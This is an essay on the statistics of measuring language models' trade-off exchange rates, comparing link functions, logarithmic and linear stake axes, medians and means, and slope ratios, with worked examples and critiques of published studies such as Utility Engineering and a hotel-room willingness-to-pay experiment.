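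If the line kept that slope but crossed zero at $8, where the observed share is one half, the curve would fall so slowly below $8 that it would predict 154 decisions to act at the four lowest stakes, where the model acted 94 times. Over all seven stakes it would predict 419, compared with the 350 observed. A maximum-likelihood logistic fit with an intercept always makes the predicted total equal the observed total. At this slope, that requires lowering the whole line. Because the line rises, lowering it moves the crossing to the right, to $13.30.

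A logarithmic axis can also be the wrong choice. If the same seven counts had come from stakes of $10, $20, $30, up to $70, the linear fit would be nearly perfect, with an indifference point of $40. The logarithmic fit would put the indifference point at about $37, with a deviance of about 16. This error is smaller, partly because these stakes span a factor of seven instead of 64.

### Power transforms

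There is a middle course between the two axes, which is to raise the stake to a power, $x = S^{\rho}$. With $\rho = 1$ the axis is linear. As $\rho$ approaches zero the axis becomes logarithmic, which is easier to see in the rescaled version

$$x = \frac{S^{\rho}-1}{\rho} \;\longrightarrow\; \ln S \quad \text{as } \rho \to 0.$$

A square root ($\rho = 0.5$) gives intermediate results for the dinner example:

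| Axis | Indifference point | Deviance | Predicted share at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | $8.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Square root | $10.40 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Linear | $13.30 | 63 | 0.18 |

Powers accept a stake of zero, and a change of unit only rescales the slope. A researcher can also estimate $\rho$ from the data instead of picking an axis in advance. However, this adds a third coefficient, which a handful of stakes over a modest range may not be enough to estimate precisely. An asymmetric link can bend a curve much as a power does, so the data may also fail to distinguish a curved axis from a skewed error distribution. It makes sense to use an estimated $\rho$ to check whether a linear or logarithmic axis is adequate, but to be wary of reading it as a fact about the model's values.

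### Ranks are not amounts

These considerations don't help when the stake has no unit, as in Keeling and colleagues' pain game. Its 0 to 10 scale comes from a rating question that clinicians use with patients. The question fixes the two ends, "no pain" and "worst pain imaginable", and the order of the levels between them. It does not establish that level 4 is twice as bad as level 2, or that the step from 2 to 4 equals the step from 6 to 8. One could renumber the levels in any way that keeps their order, so neither a linear nor a logarithmic axis has a physical meaning here.

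The majority choice changes between the same two neighbouring levels however the levels are numbered. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those were levels 2 and 3. The decimals in a switch point depend on the numbering, so the 5.15 that *Beyond Mimicry* gives for capability restrictions is best read as "between 5 and 6".

Keeling and colleagues also ran their game with eight verbal descriptions of pain: extremely mild, very mild, mild, moderate, intense, very intense, extremely intense and excruciating. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traces such decisions inside a language model, reuses them. Coding these descriptions as 1 to 8 and fitting a curve assumes that the step from "moderate" to "intense" is as large as the step from "intense" to "very intense".

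*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) calculates exchange rates between moral foundations (basic concerns such as care and loyalty) using four levels of intensity, coded −2, −1, +1 and +2. It fits a linear model that predicts the rating of each combination of two foundations from their codes, and the ratio of the two slopes is the exchange rate. On this measure, one unit of loyalty is worth 1.57 units of care. But the coding makes the step from −1 to +1 twice as long as the step from −2 to −1, and the size of a "unit" of loyalty depends on which loyalty items represent neighbouring levels. The raw rates depend on the item that anchors each level, as the paper notes, so the 1.57 would not carry over to another set of items.

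Huang used a stance scale based on each model's own ratings, which is better than arbitrarily numbering the levels 1 to 10. The rating question had 24 versions, which varied in wording, scale (0–10 or 0–100) and which end of the scale was favourable. This approach assumes that a model's ratings are a sound measure of how far apart two things are. There is direct evidence on this assumption for amounts of money.

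### How language models rate amounts of money

A model's internal representation of numbers might suggest which axis to use. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the internal states that small open-weight models produce for different numbers, durations and lengths. In the two main models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, logarithmic spacing described these distances better than linear spacing in all 96 combinations of model, type of quantity and layer. A plausible reason is that small numbers are far more common than large ones in text, and a logarithmic code represents small numbers more precisely.

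Although both models' internal spacing was logarithmic for numerical quantities, durations and lengths, only Llama compared numerical quantities with a precision in the human range, and both models performed at chance when comparing durations and lengths. Cacioli also found that interventions in the layers with the clearest logarithmic pattern had little specific effect on comparisons. The internal spacing is therefore weak evidence about choices, especially as both models are small.

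Marks and Vollberg studied behaviour directly. In their rating task, a model had a 50 percent chance of winning or losing a stated sum between £0.20 and £12, and it had to rate how the outcome would feel on a scale from −50 to +50. They simulated 30 participants per model, each a separate series of calls with its own random stimuli, and fitted a power function to the ratings for gains and another to the ratings for losses:

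$$v(x) = \beta x^{\rho}$$

When the nine chat models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, which makes the functions extremely curved. £12 is 60 times £0.20, but with an exponent of 0.2 its rating is only 2.3 times as high. With an exponent of 0.01 its rating is only 4 percent higher, so the ratings show whether the model won but barely distinguish between amounts.

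Two of the models also rated the outcomes in two other conditions. In one, they could see their own earlier ratings. In the other, they rated all the outcomes in a single prompt.

| Exponent (gains / losses) | Each outcome alone | Earlier ratings in view | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.34 / 0.45 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

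The same model therefore seems to need a nearly logarithmic axis in one format and a nearly linear one in another. Marks and Vollberg repeated the experiment with stock prices that rose or fell by some percentage, and the exponents were 0.26–0.43 when outcomes were rated alone and 0.98–0.99 when they were rated together.

I would not take either extreme as the model's true valuation of money. At the curved end, GPT-4o mini's fitted rating for a gain of £1 was already 47.9 on a scale that stops at 50, which left almost no room for higher ratings of larger gains. At the linear end, 25 of the 30 simulated GPT-5 nano participants gave the amount back as the rating, with +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. Those ratings are perfectly linear, but they may reflect how the model fills in a list more than how it values money. The middle condition is the most convincing evidence that comparison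 matters, because the exponents rose even though the model still gave one rating per prompt.

### How they choose between amounts of money

A trade-off curve is fitted to choices, and in this study the models' choices look quite different from their isolated ratings. When the same nine models chose between a 50:50 gamble and a sure amount, five of them, including Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 94 to 100 percent of the gambles worth more on average than the sure amount and at most 10 percent of those worth less. The other four followed expected value less closely. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, took the gamble in 54 percent of the trials where it was worth less.

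These choices are incompatible with the isolated ratings. If Kimi K2.5 valued gains with the exponent of 0.2 from its ratings, it would be indifferent between a 50 percent chance of £10 and a sure £0.31, since $10 \times 0.5^{1/0.2} = 0.31$, and it would turn down nearly every favourable gamble on gains. Using isolated ratings to choose the axis for a choice experiment would therefore give far too much curvature.

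Marks and Vollberg also estimated exponents from the choices themselves, and these ranged from 0.22 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed expected value closely despite an exponent of 0.34. This is possible because the estimates come from gambles with equal chances of a gain and a loss, where the alternative is to receive nothing. If gains and losses have the same exponent and the same weight, such a gamble is attractive whenever the gain is larger than the loss, whatever the exponent is. The exponent affects only how consistently the model prefers the better option. At 0.34, the case for a gamble that wins £2 or loses £1 is about 3.5 times as strong as the case for one that wins £10 or loses £9, while at an exponent near 1 the two cases are about equally strong.

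A logarithmic axis could suit Gemini's trade-off curve even though its preferences follow expected value. Its choices are compatible with money having a constant value per pound, combined with answers that become less consistent when two amounts are close in relative terms. The logarithmic fit would then reflect proportional noise rather than diminishing value.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal probability. The study then found the sure amount that the model treated as equally good. This amount equals the expected value if value is linear in money, and is 13 percent lower at every scale if value is logarithmic.

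Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about 5 percent below the expected value for the $10 gamble and roughly 15 percent below it at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 percent below, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of the expected value throughout. If value is a fixed power of money, the percentage gap should be the same at every scale. No fixed exponent therefore fits the four frontier models across the whole range, and an axis that works well for stakes of tens of dollars may be wrong for millions.

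### One stake at a time, or all together

If seeing options together makes ratings more linear, it might also move indifference points. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing, against a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. They presented the eleven sure payments either together in one context or each in its own. Claude Opus 5's indifference point differed by 1.46 tokens between the two formats, a large difference for a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens. The indifference points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not change. Early GPT models in the same study came closer to expected value when they saw all the options together or wrote out their reasoning first. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that seeing the options together and reasoning in writing both make expected value easier to calculate, and that newer models tend to calculate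 it in any format.

Showing all the stakes at once is not always better, because it can make small models' answers less consistent. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave models 25 budget decisions either in one prompt or one after another, and scored how consistent the answers were with maximising any stable set of preferences. On the decisions about risk, putting everything in one prompt lowered the score of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.98 to 0.74 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.95 to 0.84. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored almost 1 either way. Wang and colleagues also found that offering a fixed list of answers instead of an open question significantly changed 11 of 20 average decisions in economic games.

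A typical graded dilemma is somewhere between these formats. The model chooses between two options, but only one of them is an amount of money. The prompt for an $8 loss does not mention that other prompts ask about $1 or $64. A model shown only "$8" may give more compressed responses than it would if the prompt included the whole ladder. I have not seen a direct test of this for moral trade-offs. A simple one would be to ask the same dilemma in both formats and fit each set of answers on both axes.

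### When the prompt itself changes units

Using either axis assumes that a model responds to the amount itself and not to how it is written. If that assumption holds, rewriting a dilemma from dollars into cents would stretch the curve by a factor of 100 on a linear axis and shift it sideways by the logarithm of 100 on a logarithmic axis. On both axes, an indifference point of $8 would become 800 cents.

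*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The prompt stated the outcomes as penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10. They multiplied all four penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, and ran 200 games per model and factor across five languages and different personas.

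In standard game theory, this multiplication is only a change of units. It does not alter which action is best or how the outcomes compare. All five models changed their behaviour anyway:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 |
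| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 |

Grok cooperated in 27 percent of decisions at a factor of 0.01, 82 percent at 0.25, 63 percent at 0.5, 91 percent at 2, 65 percent at 100 and 87 percent at 1,000. A curve that only rises or only falls cannot follow that pattern on a linear axis, a logarithmic axis or any power scale between them.

The result needs some care when applied to trade-off curves. The prompts made the penalties in a story about a criminal interrogation larger or smaller while the rest of the story stayed the same, which is different from expressing one fixed penalty in two units, such as "$5" and "500 cents". A model that gave weight to loyalty between suspects could reasonably act differently when the penalties were a thousand times as large. Han and colleagues also note that the prediction of no change holds only for an agent whose choices depend only on the stated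 penalties. Another of their candidate explanations is the way models represent numbers below 1, which would fit the largest changes occurring at the small factors. In a small control with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, writing the penalties with three decimals instead of two made no detectable difference, so an extra trailing zero is probably not the cause.

To test directly whether a model is responding to the printed number in a graded dilemma, researchers can write the same stakes in two units. If the indifference point is $8 in one version and 1,200 cents in the other, the model is responding partly to the printed number. The exchange rate then depends on the prompt as well as the model, and changing the axis will not make the two versions agree. Until a model has been tested this way, it is sensible to avoid stakes written as fractions of a unit, and to choose the axis using answers to prompts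 with the same format, units and range of stakes as those the exchange rate is meant to describe.

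## How much does the exchange rate itself depend on these choices?

The answer depends on which of three quantities researchers mean by "exchange rate". Usually it is the indifference point, such as the $8 loss at which a model is as likely to interrupt a user's dinner as not. If researchers vary both sides of the dilemma, such as the size of the loss and the length of the interruption, it can be the ratio of the two slopes, in dollars per minute. Economists who run surveys often want the mean of the thresholds at which individual answers switch from one option to the other.

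| Quantity | Effect of the link | Effect of the axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference point | Tiny between logistic and probit, larger with an asymmetric link | Often large if the stakes span a wide range |
| Ratio of two slopes | Small if the questions are well chosen | Linear gives a constant price, logarithmic gives an exponent |
| Mean threshold | Large, even between logistic and probit | Large |

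### The mean and the median of the same curve

A trade-off curve also describes a distribution of thresholds. If a model acts in 27 percent of its answers at $4, then 27 percent of the thresholds are $4 or less. The indifference point is the median threshold. The mean threshold is the area between the curve and the 100 percent line:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^\infty \big(1-P(S)\big)\,dS$$

Three of the stakes in the dinner example, $4, $8 and $16, have shares of 27, 50 and 73 percent. On a logarithmic axis, a logistic curve and a probit curve can each pass exactly through all three points, and both have a median of $8.

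The logistic curve has a slope of $b = \ln(0.73/0.27)/\ln 2 = 1.435$ on the natural-log axis, and its mean is

$$8 \times \frac{\pi/b}{\sin(\pi/b)} = 8 \times 2.687 = 21.50 \text{ dollars.}$$

For the probit curve, the logarithms of the thresholds have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma = \ln 2/\Phi^{-1}(0.73) = 1.131$. Its mean is

$$8 \times e^{\sigma^2/2} = 8 \times 1.896 = 15.17 \text{ dollars.}$$

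The logistic mean is 42 percent higher than the probit mean, although the two curves match at every tested stake. The area up to $16 is almost the same under both, $8.87 for the logistic and $8.90 for the probit. The difference in means comes entirely from stakes above $16, where this version of the experiment has no data.

The choice of link can change the mean even more than this. If the shares were one third, one half and two thirds, the logistic slope would be exactly 1 and the mean would be infinite, because the curve would approach 100 percent too slowly for the area above it to be finite. The probit mean would be $29. Steeper curves are less sensitive to the choice of link. In the confidence dilemma, where both links put the indifference point at $582, the means are about $980 for the logistic and $890 for the probit.

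Economists have struggled with this for decades in contingent valuation surveys, which ask people whether they would pay a stated price for something that has no market, such as the protection of a wetland. A government that wants the total value to the public needs the mean, since the total is the mean times the number of people. The median only gives the price that half of them would pay. In most of these surveys from 1995 to 2014, at least a fifth of respondents still said yes to the highest price, so the mean depended heavily on the part of the curve above that price, where there were no data.

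Ready and Hu (1995), in *Statistical Approaches to the Fat Tail Problem for Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, point out that an unrealistically fat upper tail makes the estimated mean too high. Cutting the tail off at some price gives a lower bound on the true mean. They also offer a best guess of the full mean but warn that it tends to be highly variable because it extrapolates beyond the data.

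A lower bound on the mean threshold doesn't require fitting a curve. In the dinner example, 23 percent of the thresholds lie between $4 and $8, 23 percent between $8 and $16, and 27 percent above $16. Counting each threshold at the bottom of its range gives a mean of at least $0.23 \times 4 + 0.23 \times 8 + 0.27 \times 16 = 7.08$ dollars, whatever the link or axis.

### Does one model have a mean threshold?

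In a survey, thresholds vary from person to person. When a researcher asks one model the same question 100 times, the answers vary because of random sampling, and there is no population whose values could be added up. Economists often use a *mixed logit*, which lets preferences differ between people. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* instead uses a plain multinomial logit, because it treats one model's answers under one prompt setup as draws from a single distribution.

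The mean threshold of a single model also depends on the sampling temperature, so a mean reported as the price of an undisturbed dinner would mostly reflect that setting. Suppose the three shares above came from single-letter answers at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the logistic slope would double and the mean would fall from $21.50 to $9.85. At temperature 2, the slope would halve to 0.72 and the mean would be infinite. The median would be $8 at all three temperatures.

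A mean makes sense when there is a real population of cases. Suppose a company uses one model as an assistant for thousands of users, and the model's indifference point for a dinner depends on the information it has about each user. If the indifference points for three equally common types of user are $2, $8 and $32, the mean is $14 per dinner, and the company could multiply that by the number of dinners. It should estimate each type's indifference point separately and then average them, because the mean of one pooled curve would mix real differences between users with sampling noise.

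To answer a question like "how much money will users lose because the assistant kept quiet?", the company would need the choice share at each size of loss and the number of losses of that size, not just the mean or the median.

### Varying both sides

So far only one side of the dilemma has varied. Now suppose the researcher varies both the loss $S$, in dollars, and the length of the interruption $T$, in minutes. On linear axes the fitted model is

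$$P(\text{act}) = F(b_0 + b_S S - b_T T)$$

With linear axes, the loss has to rise by $b_T/b_S$ dollars for each extra minute of interruption to keep the probability the same. This rate is constant, so if $b_S = 0.10$ and $b_T = 0.05$, a minute is worth $0.50, whether it is the second or the sixtieth.

That rate is the price of an *additional* minute. The total price of an interruption can also include a fixed part, because the indifference point for a symmetric link is $(b_T T - b_0)/b_S$. If $b_0 = -0.30$, the indifference point is a loss of $3 plus $0.50 per minute of interruption. A 10-minute interruption then has a total price of $8, an average of $0.80 per minute, though each additional minute adds only $0.50.

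On logarithmic axes, $S$ and $T$ are replaced by their logarithms, and the points of indifference follow a power law:

$$S = k\,T^{\,r}, \qquad r = \frac{b_T}{b_S}, \qquad k = e^{-b_0/b_S}$$

Here the ratio of slopes, $r$, has no unit. If $r = 0.8$, an interruption 1 percent longer needs a loss about 0.8 percent larger to balance it. Reporting this as "80 cents per minute" would be a mistake. The table shows how the prices differ if both fits have an indifference point of $5 for 10 minutes and the linear one has no fixed part.

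| Interruption | Linear: total price | Logarithmic: total price | Logarithmic: price per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | $0.50 | $0.79 | $0.79 |
| 10 minutes | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| 60 minutes | $30.00 | $20.97 | $0.35 |

Even at a single point, the logarithmic fit gives two rates. At 10 minutes the average price is $0.50 per minute, but the next minute adds only $r \times S/T = 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.40$ dollars. The power law reduces to a constant price only when $r = 1$. An exchange rate from a logarithmic fit must therefore be stated with a quantity, such as "$0.50 per minute for interruptions of 10 minutes".

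Both versions also assume that the two sides add up inside $F$. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* tested something similar by asking ten models to compare people described by two acts each. The summed ratings of the separate acts explained 73 percent of the variance in the ratings of the people. But all ten models rated a person with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues, even though the summed ratings were nearly equal. A constant rate can therefore summarize most judgments well and still be wrong in a consistent direction for extreme ones.

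### When does a ratio of slopes survive a wrong link?

Fitting a logistic curve instead of a probit one multiplies the slopes by about 1.7. If it multiplies both slopes by the same factor, the factor cancels and the ratio does not change. The economist Paul Ruud gave conditions for this in 1983. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, studied a broader class of methods and allowed the true link to be completely arbitrary. In large samples, the estimated slopes are then correct up to one common multiplier if three conditions hold:

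1. The answers depend on the variables only through one weighted sum, such as $V = b_0 + b_S S - b_T T$.
2. The fitting method minimises a convex function that has a proper minimum. Maximum likelihood with a logistic or probit link normally meets this condition.
3. Among questions with the same $V$, the average of each variable is a linear function of $V$.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A wrong link produces errors that depend on $V$. For example, it may predict too many "act" answers when $V is very high or very low. Maximum likelihood adjusts the slopes to reduce these errors. If the average loss and the average length of interruption both change linearly with $V$, neither variable can help correct a curved error on its own, so the best fit only shifts and stretches the whole sum. If one of the averages is curved, adjusting that variable's slope can correct part of the error,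 which changes the ratio of the slopes.

In his proof, Ruud assumed that a best fit with the right proportions exists but did not show that the common multiplier is positive. A multiplier of zero would make the variables look irrelevant, and a negative one would reverse their effects. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (Chang, Park and Yan, 2025) proves that the multiplier is positive under essentially the same conditions.

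The condition on averages holds when the variables have a joint normal distribution, or more generally an elliptical one. Many experiments with language models use a few fixed levels instead. The following invented example shows how much that can matter. A researcher asks three questions on a linear axis:

- With a $20 loss and a 30-minute interruption, the model acts in 50 percent of its answers.
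- With a $30 loss and a 30-minute interruption, it acts in 73 percent.
- With a $20 loss and a 20-minute interruption, it acts in 95 percent.

Every link can match these three shares exactly, since the model has three coefficients. The price of a minute is still different for each:

| Link, fitted to "act" | Price of one minute |
| --- | --- |
| Complementary log-log | $2.30 |
| Probit | $2.68 |
| Logistic | $2.96 |
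| Log-log | $3.30 |
| Cauchit | $7.16 |

The extra $10 raises the share to 73 percent, and the shorter interruption raises it to 95 percent. The links give different values for how much further 95 percent is from one half than 73 percent is. The researcher can avoid this problem by choosing changes with similar effects. If cutting the interruption by four minutes also raised the share to 73 percent, every link in the table would give $10/4 = $2.50 per minute.

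Ruud called the assumption behind his result "too restrictive to be generally applicable", as quoted in Cramer (2005), *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*. Cramer's simulations are more encouraging. He generated samples of 3,000 answers that depended on two normally distributed variables, and fitted a logistic model even when the true errors had another distribution. In an extreme case, where the errors could take only two values, the average estimate of one variable's slope fell from 1.005 to 0.835, but that variable's average effect on the choice probability fell only from 0.128 to 0.121. The results for the other slope were almost identical.

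However, these simulations are a weak test of the ratio. The two variables had the same distribution and the same true slope, so by symmetry the ratio would have been close to 1 under any link.

Survey researchers have to work with the variables they find, though Chang and colleagues mention that they can reweight their observations to make the variables look normally distributed. Someone who writes graded dilemmas can choose the stakes, so they could draw them from a bell-shaped distribution on whichever axis the fit will use.

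None of this guarantees a correct indifference point, because the indifference point depends on the intercept, and a wrong link can shift the intercept as well as rescale the slopes. With a single stake there is no ratio of slopes to preserve, so the theorem guarantees little more than the correct sign. The theorem's first condition also requires the weighted sum to use the right scale for each variable, so the theorem doesn't apply if the model responds to $\ln S$ and the researcher enters $S$.

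Robust standard errors don't solve the problem. Guggisberg (2018) argues in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors* that they give a correct interval only if the estimate approaches the right value in large samples, which it usually doesn't when the choice model is misspecified. When the slope-ratio conditions hold, robust errors are useful for testing claims about the ratio.

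### A ratio of slopes in practice: hotel rooms

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* asked models to choose a hotel room for a user in 240 dilemmas. Each room had one of five prices, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 per night, and differed in six other ways, such as the view, the floor and access to the hotel club. The study estimated all the slopes in a single fit, with price on a linear axis, and calculated the exchange rate for each feature by dividing its slope by the slope of price.

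For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the slopes were 3.09 for a harbour view and −13.25 for price, both measured per standard deviation. One standard deviation is 0.5 for the view, which is coded 0 or 1, and about HK$566 for the price. The model's willingness to pay for a view is therefore

$$\frac{3.09/0.5}{13.25/566} \approx 264 \text{ Hong Kong dollars.}$$

| Willingness to pay (HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
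| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Gemini's price slope is 11 times as steep as Llama's, but its exchange rates are not 11 times smaller, because its other slopes are steeper too. An exchange rate is a ratio of slopes, so any factor they share cancels. This also makes the choice between logit and probit less important here. The study describes the errors as normally distributed, which would call for a probit, but fits a logit. With these data, the difference is unlikely to change the ranking of the features.

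Dividing by the price slope is a bigger weakness. When the prompt described the user as a business traveller whose company pays for everything, price had little effect on Gemini's choices, and the estimated value of club access rose to HK$92,562. The largest price difference between any two rooms was HK$1,600, so this estimate is best read as a sign that club access outweighed every price difference in the test. Llama's ordinary estimate of HK$1,874 is also above HK$1,600 and so describes a trade the model never faced.

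Some ratios can't be estimated or have no sensible interpretation. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so the price slope had no finite estimate. When the business traveller's profile came with three examples of past expensive choices, Gemini's price slope was positive, which would mean it preferred to pay more. The study left out both sets of results. It also dropped several smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because of positive price slopes, a strong preference for the first option, and poor fits.

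The prompt's wording had a large effect. When the researchers removed its long description of the club, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's willingness to pay for access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Apart from the cauchit, none of the links in the table above would make as large a change.

### Ten lives for one

The best-known exchange rates for language models come from *Utility Engineering*, which derived them in more steps. The researchers showed a model two outcomes, such as rescuing different numbers of people from different countries, and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they presented every pair in both orders.

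They then fitted a probit-type model to all the comparisons. As in Thurstone's account, the noise is Gaussian, but each outcome has its own variance $s^2$ as well as its own mean utility $m$. For outcomes 1 and 2,

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

At this stage, "10 lives in Japan" and "100 lives in Japan" are simply two different outcomes, and nothing in the model forces the larger number to have the higher utility. Quantities enter in a second step. For each good $X$, the researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to the estimated utilities of different quantities $N$:

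$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They dropped any good whose fit had a mean squared error above 0.05. For the remaining goods, they calculated how many units of one have the same utility as a given amount of another. From this they reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

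Setting the two utilities equal shows what such a rate depends on. If $N_J$ lives in country J have the same utility as $N_U$ lives in country U, then

$$a_U \ln N_U + b_U = a_J \ln N_J + b_J \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N_U = e^{(b_J-b_U)/a_U}\; N_J^{\,a_J/a_U}$$

This is again a power law. The table gives the number of lives in U per life in J for three values of $a_J$. It uses the invented values $a_U = 0.5$, $b_U = 0$ and $b_J = 1.151$, so one life in J equals ten in U when $N_J = 1$, whatever the value of $a_J$.

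| Lives in J | $a_J = 0.4$ | $a_J = 0.5$ | $a_J = 0.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |

"Ten lives for one" holds at every quantity only if the two slopes are equal. With $a_J = 0.4$, the rate would fall to one for one at 100,000 lives, and beyond that the model would favour country U. Each of the three pairs of curves could fit its utilities perfectly, so the limit on the fit error does not rule out a rate that changes with quantity.

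The exchange rate can also be high when the preference is weak, because the formula divides the gap $b_J - b_U$ by $a_U$ and then exponentiates the result. With a gap of 0.5, the rate for a single life is 2.7 if $a_U$ is 0.5 and 12 if $a_U$ is 0.2. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it only slightly prefers one country to the other, because it takes many more lives to offset the gap.

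The probit link affects the exchange rate much less than the logarithm does. Switching to logistic noise would mostly multiply all the utilities by a common factor, which cancels from both $(b_J-b_U)/a_U$ and $a_J/a_U$. A linear scale, which the hotel study uses for price, would be a poor choice for lives if the quantities ran from one to thousands.

*Utility Engineering* also measures an exchange rate of the simpler kind, between money now and money later. It offered models $1,000 now or a multiple of that later, fitted a logistic curve to their choices, and took the indifference point at each delay. The multiples ran from 0.5 to 30, a sixty-fold range, wide enough for the choice of axis to matter.

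### The dispute about the method

The claim about lives drew a long online debate, in which one critic accepted that there are theoretical reasons for normally distributed utilities and logarithmic curves, but thought it was a large leap from the fitted numbers to the statement that GPT-4o is willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. Someone who heard that statement would expect the model to apply the same ratio when advising on a military conflict, comparing charities, or setting safety rules for a company's workers. The experiment measured only which of two short descriptions the model picked when forced to choose, and tested none of these situations.

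Another critic reran the released code and found that the first step of the two-step fit sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, although models choose correctly when asked about such a pair directly. Such an error also affects the utility of everything compared with those two amounts. The critic suggested building the logarithmic curve into the first step, which would leave far fewer numbers to estimate.

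The paper's lead author replied that estimating each outcome freely fits the choices much better and lets researchers check whether the utilities follow a logarithmic curve. The utilities followed one surprisingly well, and the study excluded the goods whose utilities didn't. A single-step model would still need a separate variance for every outcome.

The two-step fit is better for finding the shape of the utility curve. Once the shape is settled, a single fit is better for estimating the exchange rate, because it uses all the choices at once and carries the uncertainty through to the final number. The hotel study uses a single fit, but it has to assume a linear price from the start. With either method, it would be useful to check the rate directly. If a rate of ten lives in one country to one in another is correct, the model's choices between those two options should split evenly, once their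 order is balanced.

The same critic also changed the prompt to state that if one group is saved, the other dies. The original options mention only the people who are saved, so a model might choose the news it would rather hear without assuming that the other group dies.

| GPT-4o exchange rate | Original wording, rerun | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
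| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The lead author answered that the options were meant as observations relative to an assumed baseline, so a prompt that states the deaths describes different states of the world and need not give the same utilities. He added that letting the model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one for one. His reply is a fair defence of the original numbers as answers to the original question, but it is also a reason not to quote them as the value the model places on a life.

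The new wording changed these rates by factors of 3.6 and 4.2. Reversing the direction of an asymmetric link changed the price of a confidence by a factor of 1.35. Switching axes changed the price of a dinner by a factor of 1.66, and using the logistic mean instead of the median changed it by a factor of 2.7. The comparison is rough because the examples come from different data and some are invented. Still, a researcher with time for only one robustness check on an exchange rate between lives should probably reword the question rather than try another link.

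*Utility Engineering* checked different wordings, languages and option labels, and found high correlations between the resulting utilities. But the correlation can stay high even when an exchange rate changes greatly. Suppose two countries have the same slope of 0.5, and a researcher estimates the utilities of saving 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in each. If a new wording cut the exchange rate from 10 to 1.7, the correlation between the old and new utilities would still be 0.95, because most of the variation comes from the number of lives rather than the country. To find out whether an exchange rate is stable across wordings, researchers have to calculate it separately for each one.

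## What happens when the curve is read outside the tested stakes?

A company that deploys an assistant may want to know how large a loss has to be before the assistant almost always speaks up. That loss can be far larger than any stake in the test. Estimating it from the fitted curve is *extrapolation*, and the estimate depends on the link function and stakes scale much more than the indifference point does.

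In the dinner example, 27, 50 and 73 out of 100 decisions were to interrupt at stakes of $4, $8 and $16. The table shows the stake at which each of five curves fitted to these results reaches a given choice share.

| Curve | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, logarithmic axis | $8.00 | $62 | $197 | $985 |
| Probit, logarithmic axis | $8.00 | $51 | $111 | $264 |
| Complementary log-log, logarithmic axis | $8.40 | $36 | $55 | $81 |
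| Log-log, logarithmic axis | $7.60 | $100 | $502 | $4,900 |
| Logistic, linear axis | $9.20 | $28 | $38 | $53 |

The highest indifference point is 1.2 times the lowest. At 99 percent the ratio is 13, and at 99.9 percent it is 93.

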